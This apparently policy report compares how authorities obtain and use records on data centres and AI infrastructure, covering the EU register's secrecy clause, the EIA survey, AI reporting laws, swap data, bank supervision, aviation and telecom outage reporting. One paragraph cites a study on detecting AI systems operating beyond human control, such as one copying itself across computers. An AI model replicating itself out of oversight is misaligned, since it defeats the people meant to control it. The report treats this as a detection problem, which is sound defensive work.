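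The Commission can see every entry, and each member state can see the entries from its own territory. The public can see national and EU-wide totals, which so far rest on incomplete reporting. About 770 sites, or 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, which summarises the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an article for the journalism group Investigate Europe, gives the same rate and adds that the Commission considers only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the errors are spread evenly, the register has sound data for the equivalent of about 29% of eligible sites. It could cover a higher share of electricity use, because the 36% is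 a share of sites regardless of their size. Reporting may also have improved in later rounds.

The gaps can skew the published averages. The 87% in IIR's title covers only the sites that reported, and operators with good figures have more reason to report. If the missing sites were of similar size but got 60% of their energy from renewable sources, the true average would be about 70%.

### How lobbyists' wording entered the law

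The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, already limited publication to aggregate data. But the database would contain each site's entry, and a competitor or campaign group could request it under the EU's laws on access to documents. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, raised this risk in January 2024 and proposed a new paragraph to prevent it. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft proposed an identical one. The Commission adopted the paragraph almost word for word in March.

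The paragraph requires the Commission and member states to keep each site's figures confidential, and classes them all as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres". Officials can refuse requests for documents or environmental information on grounds of commercial interest. They would normally have to judge whether a particular figure qualified, but the paragraph makes every figure qualify in advance. In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all of this information.

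DIGITALEUROPE asked authorities to erase each site's figures within two years, but the adopted articles contain no such rule. Erasure would have made it much harder to see whether sites gradually used more of their connection capacity. Operators must keep records of their measurement methods for at least ten years. The group also asked the Commission to drop several indicators, including the floor area of computer rooms, which remained. Two of its members, Danfoss and Siemens, disagreed with part of that request.

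The Commission told Investigate Europe that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is true of the published data, but the draft's articles did not exempt individual entries from requests for documents. An unnamed official said that the Commission had analysed the comments it received and adopted a text reflecting them. It is not unusual for a government to accept a lobbyist's suggestion, so it matters more whether the reasons for accepting this one were good enough.

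### The arguments over secrecy

The Commission's official reason, given in the regulation's preamble, is that the directive protects trade secrets and requires the database to be public in aggregate, so everything operators report must stay confidential. This doesn't follow, because the directive protects only information that is secret under other laws, and the rule about the database does not stop operators from publishing their own figures. Another part of the same preamble says that operators should make each site's information public. EUDCA, an association of European data-centre companies, also finds the directive and the clause "hard to reconcile". In its view, what becomes public about a site depends on how each member state turns the directive into national law.

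People close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner a more practical reason, which was that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Most operators failed to report even with a promise of secrecy, though fewer still might have reported without it. But reporting is compulsory, and penalties would be a more direct way to get operators to comply.

Industry has a stronger argument about competitors. DIGITALEUROPE argues that rivals who knew how many server racks a site contained could work out what hardware it used and which services it offered, especially if they had other indicators. Figures on energy and data traffic might also help attackers choose the most important targets. Landlords have a further problem because they must collect figures from tenants whose contracts may make those figures confidential.

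These arguments justify secrecy for some indicators much better than for others. A rival could learn a lot from data traffic but probably little from the amount of water a site uses. Attackers can already find the largest sites from satellite photographs. DIGITALEUROPE itself suggested, as one option, guidance based on a draft study for the Commission that marked data storage, processing and traffic as unsuitable for publication at site level. The Commission could have met most of the industry's concerns by protecting those figures and leaving the others open to requests.

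Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, particularly the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, thinks officials should decide what to protect case by case. The scholars' argument is probably stronger for figures such as the amount of fuel that backup generators burn, which affects air pollution around a site, than for figures such as the floor area of a computer room, which is barely environmental information.

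These opinions are not court judgments, but they have had some political effect. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, to delete it. The Commission was then revising the regulation and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

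### A public grade for each site

The revision would make a little more information public. Under a March 2026 draft, as summarised by the law firm Philip Lee, the database would issue a public label for each reporting site every year, with grades for energy and water efficiency. Everything else would remain confidential. If the Commission adopts the draft unchanged, the first labels will be due by 15 August 2027.

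The energy grade depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), a standard measure of how much energy goes on cooling and other overheads:

PUE = energy used by the whole site / energy used by its computers

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) give an A to sites with a PUE of up to 1.15, a B up to 1.25 and a C up to 1.35. Because PUE is a ratio, a site ten times the size of another can get the same grade, so residents could not learn from the grade how much electricity their local data centre used.

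The grade can also get worse when a site saves energy. Suppose a site uses 50 million kilowatt-hours a year, of which its computers use 40 million. Its PUE is 1.25, which earns a B. The operator then switches off idle servers that used 10 million, which saves another million in cooling. The site now uses 39 million and its computers use 30 million. Its PUE has risen to 1.30, so the site drops to a C despite using 22% less energy.

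Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the draft for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment itself. EY, AIT & Borderstep Institute (2025) had recommended a label with broader criteria in a study for the Commission. Such a label would describe a site more fully, but a figure for server efficiency might also reveal more about the operator's hardware.

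### The American pilots and Form EIA-872

The United States is at an earlier stage. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency within the Department of Energy, began three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026. It sent online questionnaires to companies in Texas and Washington state, and interviewed others in person in northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in these places and asked each to report on at least one centre.

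In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA (2026) described the pilots as a way to find out which questions produced good answers. The pilots covered electricity use, cooling, servers and on-site power plants. To save time, each site would answer only some of the questions. The agency planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, and then a mandatory national survey.

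The Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the pilots covered only a fraction of American data centres and that a company could choose to report on just one site. That would seriously weaken an official estimate, since companies might pick their most efficient buildings. It matters less in a test of a questionnaire, although the EIA could miss problems that arise only at badly run sites.

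The EIA published its proposal for the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. The survey would cover every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, or just under nine hours each, at a cost of about $1.2 million. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) adds that the definition of a data centre includes separate areas within larger buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

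The first survey would take place in 2027 and cover the previous year. It still needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and the public can comment until 26 January 2027. The EIA had told Warren it was planning a mandatory survey, but the notice does not specify whether companies would have to answer. Only 36% of eligible sites reported in the first round of Europe's compulsory scheme, so a voluntary American survey could easily miss most of the industry.

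Measured figures would be much better than current estimates, which depend heavily on assumptions. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, notes that studies' estimates of the electricity needed to answer one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

Utilities may soon provide a second source of data. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, which utilities already fill in. Their figures would come from meters, so the agency could use them to check what data centres reported about themselves.

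### Why a regulator could not use a company's answer

The EIA would publish the survey's results only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. An agency that collects information under a promise to use it only for statistics cannot disclose an identifiable answer for any other purpose without the respondent's consent. The law does not count regulation, law enforcement or any other decision about a particular respondent's rights or benefits as a statistical use. An official who wilfully discloses protected answers can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

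A utility regulator may therefore use the survey's totals but not an individual answer. Suppose a data centre reports that it uses 30 megawatts of a 100-megawatt connection, and its utility asks the regulator to approve a second line for the site. The EIA would have evidence that the line might be unnecessary but couldn't share it with the regulator. The regulator would have to use its own powers to get the figure from the utility or the company.

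This restriction is useful because a company is more likely to admit that much of its equipment is idle if nobody can use the admission against it. If regulators could read the forms, companies would have an incentive to tailor their answers to regulators, and the national totals might become less accurate.

Even totals can reveal confidential figures when few companies contribute to them. If a state publishes that its two data centres together use 500 million kilowatt-hours, the operator that uses 300 million can work out that its rival uses 200 million. Statistical agencies usually withhold such totals or combine them with others. Published data may therefore be least detailed for areas with only one or two large sites, where residents and local officials might most want the information.

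### How vetted researchers get in

American law lets some outsiders work with individual answers. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026) describes the procedure for getting access to the agency's confidential data in general. Researchers, federal agencies, and state, local and tribal governments can apply, but only "for the purposes of developing evidence".

Applicants start with a public catalogue that describes the confidential datasets without showing their contents, although it may not list every dataset. They then apply through a shared government website, where they describe their research question and methods and explain why public data would not be enough. The agency that owns the data can approve the project, reject it or ask for changes.

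After approval, the researcher's employer must sign an agreement with the EIA, and each member of the team must complete training, confirm that they are a US citizen and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Team members then become temporary agents of the EIA and can work with the data at its headquarters in Washington. The agency expects about 20 people a year to complete this paperwork, spending about five hours each.

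If the EIA opens the data-centre survey to such projects, a state regulator could use it to improve its general rules. For example, its researchers might find that similar sites typically use half their design capacity in their first two years. The regulator could then require every developer to accept a gradual increase in capacity. But it could not reject a company's application because of what the researchers had read about that company.

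The EU regulation has no comparable procedure. It gives only the Commission and member states a right to see individual entries. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam who estimates AI's environmental effects, told Schmidt and Joyner that "you typically have to bend over backward to come up with any numbers."

### Who can see one site's record and act on it

| User | European register | Proposed American survey |
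|---|---|---|
| Agency that runs it | Commission sees every site and may use the data for planning and policy | EIA sees every answer but may use it only for statistics |
| Government where the site is | Member state sees sites in its territory and may use the data for planning | State sees totals, or individual answers for approved research |
| Grid company or local utility | No right of access under the regulation | Totals only |
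| Outside researcher | No right of access under the regulation | Individual answers, if the EIA approves the project |
| Public | Totals, and grades from 2027 under the draft | Totals |

The European register is therefore more useful to an official dealing with a particular site. The regulation describes its data as a basis for "evidence-based planning and decision making", and the confidentiality clause restricts disclosure but not internal use. But access helps only if the figures are reliable and arrive in time, and the official has the power to act on them.

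Neither register would be quick enough for many grid decisions. A European site did not have to report the electricity it used in January 2025 to the database until May 2026. Both schemes also mainly cover sites already running, although, according to the Philip Lee summary, the EU's draft would let operators of unfinished sites voluntarily report the performance they expect. An official deciding whether to connect a proposed data centre could use the registers to learn how similar sites have performed, but would have to look elsewhere for the developer's plans and its customer's contract.

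ARI argues that uncertainty about data centres forces grid operators to plan too cautiously, which raises costs for customers. It wants Congress to require detailed, standardised reports to the EIA. Better totals would help with national forecasts, but a grid operator sizing a particular line needs figures for the specific site. The EIA could not share those figures if it had collected them only for statistics. PJM's planned registry could meet this need, because utilities would supply its data for running the grid.

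A European government can see a site's figures but may be unable to act on them. The regulation requires operators to report, but not to use less power or give up spare capacity, and the European Commission was still planning to begin work on minimum performance standards. A ministry that found a site using a tenth of its installed capacity would need another law to make the operator release the rest. The regulation also gives the local grid company no right to see the site's entry, even though that company has to find power for the next customer.

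## Which authorities can obtain evidence and act on it

To act on evidence, an authority needs a legal mandate that covers the problem, the power to demand the record, staff who can interpret it, and a remedy to apply. It needs all four before the decision is due. For example, a European ministry that finds a data centre using a tenth of its capacity lacks a remedy if it can't make the operator give up the rest.

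The ministry lacks only the remedy, but other authorities have different gaps. The European overseers of banks' critical technology suppliers can demand records from Amazon's cloud business, but they have no mandate to act if it overcharges an AI developer. NERC lacked the power to demand data centres' settings when it issued its May 2026 alert on large loads. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had a mandate, reporting rules and penalties when it began collecting records of certain financial contracts at the end of 2012, but its staff could not make sense of the data.

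### Where the powers fall short

The table shows the usual position in the United States, though state regulators' powers vary.

| Question | Evidence holder | Authority with a remedy | Its power to demand the record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the capacity used? | Cloud provider, AI developer | Legislature or agency that grants subsidies | Can make usage logs a condition of payment | No routine access, and the applicant may not have the logs |
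| What does it cost? | Cloud provider, landlord, lender | Bank supervisor | Can read a bank's loan files | Weak view of lenders that are not banks |
| Who controls it? | Chip maker, cloud provider, investors | Competition authority | Can order firms to hand over contracts and internal papers | A remedy can take years |
| What does it do to the grid? | Developer, data-centre operator, utility | State utility regulator | Can demand the utility's records, but often not its customer's | Developer's other requests and customer contract |

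The largest gap is in monitoring utilisation, which no authority has a standing duty to do. A development agency can ask for usage logs when a company applies for a subsidy, and refuse to pay without them. But if a state's tax relief applies automatically to every data centre above a certain size, no authority decides on individual sites, so none has an occasion to ask for the logs.

The applicant may not have the logs either. If it is only the landlord, as Crusoe and Blue Owl are at Abilene, it could truthfully tell an agency that it didn't know how busy the chips were. The agency could require the landlord to include a lease term obliging the tenant to send the logs directly to the agency. It would have to do this before the tenant signed, because it has little leverage over a company it isn't paying. The agency could also pay the subsidy in yearly instalments, so that it could stop paying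 if the chips sat idle after the site opened.

Bank supervisors have power only over banks. They can make a bank hold more capital, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses, against risky loans. They can't do the same to Blackstone, which is lending alongside three banks to the vehicle that will lease Broadcom's chips to Anthropic. The banks' files probably describe Blackstone's loans too, since lenders to the same borrower normally agree who gets paid first. The files are less likely to show where Blackstone got the money. If it came from insurers or pension funds, they could end up bearing the losses. If higher capital requirements make it more expensive for banks to lend to data centres, borrowers also have a reason to go to lenders that the supervisors can't inspect.

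A utility regulator may be unable to order a developer to produce its customer's contract, but it can refuse to approve the power line until the developer does so. This gives the regulator leverage before a site opens, but much less once the line exists.

### What AI laws require companies to report

Some laws apply directly to AI developers and large computing clusters. Legislators wrote them mainly to address dangerous models, so officials learn little about infrastructure from them.

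The rule that would have given authorities the most information never took effect. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report to it every quarter any AI training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster with fast links between its machines and a top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

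Each notice would have covered plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, another 14 days to complete an inadequate answer and seven to clarify it. Officials could therefore have had usable answers within a few months of a notice, much sooner than from the EU's yearly register. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters, which would have helped BIS tell inactivity from a missed report.

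The executive order behind the proposal called for the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster. Those facts would have helped a grid planner, or a competition authority trying to establish who had the chips. They would not have shown how busy the chips were, what they cost or how much electricity they used. BIS had to ask about model training, security and safety tests, and could have added other topics. But it was asking in order to judge whether American industry could support national defence, and questions about rents or household electricity bills would have fitted that purpose badly.

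BIS had not finalised the rule when the government revoked the order in January 2025. But it had already collected one round of answers through a compulsory survey it sent to developers a year earlier. Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting was workable, although nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, or knows that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, and the developer takes on extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. As evidence about infrastructure, the total has an obvious weakness, because it is the product of four quantities:

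operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × MFU × training time in seconds

About 10,000 H100s running at 36% model FLOP utilisation (MFU) would reach the threshold in 32 days, as would 20,000 H100s at 18%. The Commission couldn't tell from the compute total which of the two had been used or who owned the chips.

Developers must also document a model's computing resources, training time and known or estimated energy use, and the Commission can request this information. An official who knew the number and type of chips and the training time could calculate the MFU. But the result would cover only one training run, not the chips that answer users' questions. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. A cloud provider's bills could reveal a large error, but the duty to notify falls on the developer.

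California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that these summaries don't have to include the underlying test data, and that the state has no independent way to verify them. The law also leaves key terms undefined, such as "extensively", which sets how much a developer must use a model before a duty applies.

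Anthropic's prospectus suggested that work inside the company can take up most of a developer's spending on computing. A summary under SB 53 might tell an official that a developer was using its models to speed up its research, and describe the risks. But it would not have to include the number of chips used for the work, their suppliers, their cost or their power use.

New York's RAISE Act has similar summaries but also makes developers register, so the state at least knows who should be reporting. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would give officials much stronger powers, letting them demand a model's code, training data and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. But Kwon and Casper observe that officials would first have to know which companies to investigate, and they would have no reason to look if a model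 never leaves the company.

### Passing a record from one agency to another

Two agencies could sometimes answer a question together that neither could answer alone. Suppose one agency knows that a cluster has a top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, and another knows that a developer used the whole cluster for 60 days to train a model, performing 10²⁶ operations. Together they could calculate that the training run's MFU was about 19%.

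Secrecy laws often limit what one authority can share with another. BIS proposed to treat companies' answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information is contrary to national defence. BIS does carry out surveys at the request of other federal bodies, including the Defense Department and NASA, so its findings can be useful to them. A state regulator that wanted to know one cluster's size to plan a power line would have a much weaker claim to the information.

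Sometimes an agency can receive a record but can't use it as it would like, as with answers to the EIA's planned survey. The Commodity Exchange Act lets other federal agencies request the CFTC's confidential data for work within their own jurisdiction, but they can't disclose it except in a legal proceeding.

Sharing evidence also depends on the receiving agency's own rules. If a federal agency sends a record to a state regulator, a journalist or competitor may request it under the state's freedom-of-information law. Unless an exemption applies, the state will have to release the record, which would break the federal agency's promise of confidentiality to the company. The federal agency will therefore want a written agreement on who may read the record and how the state will handle requests. If the two agencies start negotiating only when a decision is pending, they may well finish too late.

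Often the simplest solution is for each authority to collect the record itself. A utility regulator that can't read a data-centre company's answers to the EIA can ask the company for the same figures. The company could also consent to the EIA disclosing its answers, so that the regulator could check that the two sets match. If regulators routinely demanded consent, though, the survey would lose the candour that its confidentiality is meant to encourage.

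Companies' records must also reach the people looking for problems. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists to consider how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It rates the feasibility of spotting one possible sign, an AI system copying itself across computers, as low for outsiders but high for anyone with a regulator's access. Cloud providers can see such activity, but other organisations monitor for this kind of risk, so the paper calls for formal data-sharing arrangements. The ratings are expert judgement because there was no confirmed incident to test them against.

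### The London Whale and the unreadable swap data

The CFTC's experience after the 2008 financial crisis shows that an authority can obtain records by law and still be unable to use them. The records covered swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Before the crisis, banks arranged most swaps privately, so regulators could not see who would owe what if a large bank failed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required firms to report every swap to a data repository, a company that stores the records and makes them available to the CFTC.

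In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit default swaps. A trader in its London office, nicknamed the London Whale, had built up a position with a face value of more than $150 billion, which is different from the amount the bank stood to lose.

The CFTC did not have this position in its new files because dealers only began reporting on 31 December 2012. CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia (2013) explained in *Making the CFTC's Surveillance Work* that the agency could see only the trades that had gone through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees payment. Without the private trades, it couldn't work out the bank's total exposure.

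JPMorgan's banking supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had a legal right to the bank's records but did not always get them. Treasury & Risk's *JP Morgan Misled Regulator Investors* (2013) reports that the supervisor's lead examiner at the bank told a Senate investigation that chief executive Jamie Dimon had ordered executives to stop sending some data because he thought it was too much. JPMorgan also blamed a data breach. It isn't clear that the missing data would have exposed the London position.

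Swap reporting was supposed to give the CFTC a more complete view. But in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, O'Malia (March 2013) said that staff "cannot find the London Whale in the current data files". The trades that caused the losses predated those files, so the remark is best understood as a warning that staff would miss a similar position.

The CFTC had told firms what to report but not what format to use. More than 70 dealers each sent data in the format of their own internal systems. Each swap had over a thousand fields, many of them empty, so translating everything into a common format could have required about 70,000 conversions. The CFTC's programs crashed when staff tried to load the data.

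An invented example shows why the format matters. Suppose a bank buys $50 billion of protection from each of three dealers. One dealer records the bank's full name, another an abbreviation and the third an account number. An analyst who searches for the full name will find only $50 billion of the $150 billion position and see no sign that the rest is missing.

More than a year after swap reporting began, the CFTC still couldn't use the data to measure risk, O'Malia said in a speech covered by WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform “Basic” Analysis of Swap Data*. Staff had to open each record by hand, and producing a weekly summary took two full-time economists, according to WatersTechnology's *Who Watches?*. O'Malia had a reason to stress the rules' failures, because he thought the CFTC had rushed them out. But Heath Tarbert, who later chaired the agency, also called the system unworkable.

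The main repairs came in 2020, nearly eight years after reporting began. CFTC's *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2020) set out standard fields that matched international guidance. *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Rules* (2020) put the number at 128, whereas earlier sets had sometimes run into the thousands. Dealers also had to report, for the first time, the collateral behind swaps that didn't go through a clearing house. The CFTC needs this information to judge whether the losing side could pay.

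CFTC's *Certain Swap Data Repository and Data Reporting Requirements* (2020) requires the firm that reports a swap to compare the repository's record with its own books and correct any errors. This should catch most clerical mistakes, but it is much weaker against deliberate misreporting because the same firm controls both records.

A rule on AI infrastructure could easily repeat the CFTC's mistake. If an agency asked for "utilisation" without defining it, the operator of the hypothetical 10,000-chip cluster could truthfully answer anything from 18% to 95%, and an average of such answers would be meaningless. The agency would do better to start with a few defined quantities, such as the number of chips of each type, the hours they were rented and the hours they were busy. It would also need a fixed identifier for each company and site, so that it could recognise when one developer rents from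 several landlords.

The agency could then ask a few companies for trial reports, as the EIA did with its pilots, to see whether its staff could load and compare them.

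## How other regulated sectors handle commercial secrets and classified information

An agency that collected records on AI infrastructure would have to decide who else could read them, what those readers could do with them, and how much to publish. American regulators of banks, aviation, telecoms, electricity grids and nuclear plants have all had to make these decisions, with very different results.

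### Banking: secret findings and public stress tests

Bank examiners read loan files, question managers and check how a bank measures its risks. Their findings are confidential supervisory information. According to Jones Walker's *Federal Reserve Board Finalizes Changes to Rules for the Disclosure of Confidential* (2020), this category covers examination and inspection reports, confidential reports on a bank's operations and condition, and anything derived from them. The Code of Federal Regulations also includes records from enforcement work and exempts the whole category from freedom-of-information requests.

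A bank needs legal permission to share these findings, even though they are about the bank. Since 2020 it has been able to show them to its directors, officers and employees, and in some circumstances to outside lawyers and auditors, according to the ABA Banking Journal. It no longer needs the Federal Reserve's approval before showing them to consultants and contractors. An older guide, Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*, lists people who could not see them, including potential buyers of the bank, insurers covering its directors, and people suing it. Anyone who leaks the findings may face prosecution for misusing government property.

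The restriction applies to the supervisor's records, so it doesn't make every underlying fact secret. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that a document a bank prepared for its own business remains an ordinary document in the bank's hands, although the Federal Reserve's copy is confidential. A bank could therefore give a utility regulator its own analysis of a data-centre loan if its agreement with the borrower allowed this. The Federal Reserve would have to follow its disclosure rules before sharing its copy.

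Supervisors can use the findings against the bank, unlike the answers a company gives to the EIA's statistical surveys. They can restrict the bank's growth, make it hold more capital or order it to fix a problem. The public normally learns of a finding only if it leads to a formal enforcement action.

Stress tests work differently, because the Federal Reserve publishes conclusions about named banks while keeping most of the underlying records secret. A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession:

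capital ratio after the test = (capital + income − losses) / risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with safer ones counted at less than their full value. A bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets starts with a capital ratio of 12%. If it earned $3 billion and lost $8 billion in the recession, the ratio would fall to 7%.

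The Federal Reserve first published bank stress test results in May 2009, when investors did not know which large banks were close to failing. The tests covered 19 banks and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital between them. The Treasury had promised to provide any capital that the banks could not raise from investors. Without that promise, naming the weak banks might have caused a run on them.

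Neither examinations nor stress tests prevented the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had 31 unresolved findings from supervisors when it failed. A review by the Federal Reserve Board (2023) concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did too little about the weaknesses they found. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that they "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). The Federal Reserve was criticising itself, so it probably did not exaggerate the failings.

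Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the evidence and the legal power to act, but depositors could not see the findings and so could not press supervisors to use that power. The bank was not due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024, and a test might not have helped. The severe scenario then assumed falling interest rates, whereas the bank lost money on its bonds because rates rose. A stress test of data-centre loans could fail in the same way if it modelled a fall in demand for AI but not, for example, a new chip that made older ones nearly worthless.

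### Aviation: reports that are safe to make

Aviation regulators depend on reports from people who may have made a mistake themselves. Pilots at many American airlines can report to an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the airline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and usually the pilots' union review each report. The FAA generally does not punish pilots for mistakes they report this way, unless the conduct was deliberate or criminal. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, runs a third programme. It removes names before adding reports to a public database, so publication should do little harm to the people who filed them.

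A simple calculation shows why protection from punishment matters. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty F and there is a chance q that the regulator would discover it anyway. Without protection, reporting costs F, while silence costs qF on average, so silence is cheaper unless discovery is certain. With protection, reporting costs only the effort e, and it makes sense if

e < qF

For example, if the penalty is $10,000, the chance of discovery is 10% and reporting takes $200 worth of effort, even a pilot who cared only about money would report to avoid an expected penalty of $1,000. If there were no penalty or no chance of discovery, protection would give this pilot no reason to report. Protection therefore works best alongside rules that the regulator can enforce.

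Airlines also contribute flight recorder data to a shared programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which looks for patterns across companies. The FAA has its own radar-based systems for detecting aircraft that come too close to each other. These arrangements can reveal risks that no single airline would notice, but somebody has to analyse the results and act on them.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that records had shown the danger for years. The table gives figures from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) by Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board.

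| Record | What it showed around the airport | Who used it before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports about close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines reviewed their own; the FAA had limited access |
| Cockpit collision warnings, recorded by ground receivers | About 15 a month, April 2023 to March 2025 | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor them |
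| FAA radar data on two helicopter routes | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, 2018 to 2025 | The FAA had them but did not track this measure |
| FAA automatic risk detection | 390 a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA had them; the airline did not |

These figures cover different distances and periods, so they can't be added together. But radar detected far more close encounters on two routes than pilots reported through their main voluntary programme for the whole area, which suggests that voluntary reports missed many of them.

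The FAA's automatic system also flagged 874 events around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. Homendy explains that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look for matching voluntary reports. A flight could follow every rule and still be dangerous because the helicopter route passed under the path of landing airplanes.

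Some of the controllers had identified this problem. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing part of the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The group also proposed marking dangerous areas as "hotspots" on pilots' charts. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

The Army knew even less, because it took no part in the shared programme and had no system for monitoring flight data from its helicopters. The unit's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. The crew of a helicopter without its own warning equipment could set off an alarm in an airliner and never learn of it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after investigators told it about such events, so telling operators promptly might have prevented some of them.

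The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames the FAA for not analysing the available data sufficiently or acting in time. Greater secrecy or more reports would not have corrected this. Controllers felt comfortable filing protected reports and had filed 520 about the airport since 2011. But that protection was not enough for some FAA staff, who feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. One specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final.

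The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of encounters and their locations, and promptly notify everyone involved. The database would let outsiders see which areas are dangerous without identifying pilots who reported mistakes.

### Telecoms: outage reports that few states can read

Phone companies must report serious outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. For most services, an outage counts if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 customers for half an hour. According to the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2021), the company must generally notify the regulator within two hours of determining that an outage is reportable. It then has three days to file an initial report and 30 days to file a final one. The reports cover the location, the number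 of customers potentially affected and whether the outage disrupted emergency calls.

The FCC presumes that network outage reports are confidential because they could help attackers or competitors. Until 2022 it gave direct access only to the Department of Homeland Security, which could pass information on to other agencies. Many states therefore required companies to file outage reports with them too, and these contained largely the same information as the federal ones, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Updates Network Outage Reporting Requirements* (2015) explains.

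State officials could also lack the information during an emergency. An emergency phone authority in Colorado told the FCC that the state's utility commission could have helped identify the areas affected by a cable cut in July 2019 if it had been able to read the reports.

The FCC first proposed giving states access in 2015, adopted rules in 2021 and opened the system in September 2022. Each agency can have up to five user accounts and see only events in its own jurisdiction. Users must complete security training every year, and the agency must report any improper disclosure. The FCC can withdraw an agency's access after a leak, even if the leak came from another organisation the agency had shared a report with. According to the FCC, towns and local emergency services cannot log in but can ask a participating agency for reports.

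To qualify for access to the outage reports, an agency must point to a law that makes it directly responsible for emergency management and support for first responders. The FCC proposed a broader test but adopted narrower wording from Verizon, one of the companies that file the reports. Agencies can use the reports to coordinate repairs, decide how to warn residents or study how to prevent future outages, but not to review mergers or protect consumers. The FCC thought those uses might encourage companies to add unnecessary information to their reports, making them less useful in an emergency.

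State freedom-of-information laws might force agencies to release federal secrets, so the rules also require participating agencies to let the FCC decide whether to release a report. Several state commissions said their laws allowed this. Agencies can publish combined figures that do not identify companies. During disasters, the FCC publishes daily figures, such as how many mobile phone sites are out of service in each county.

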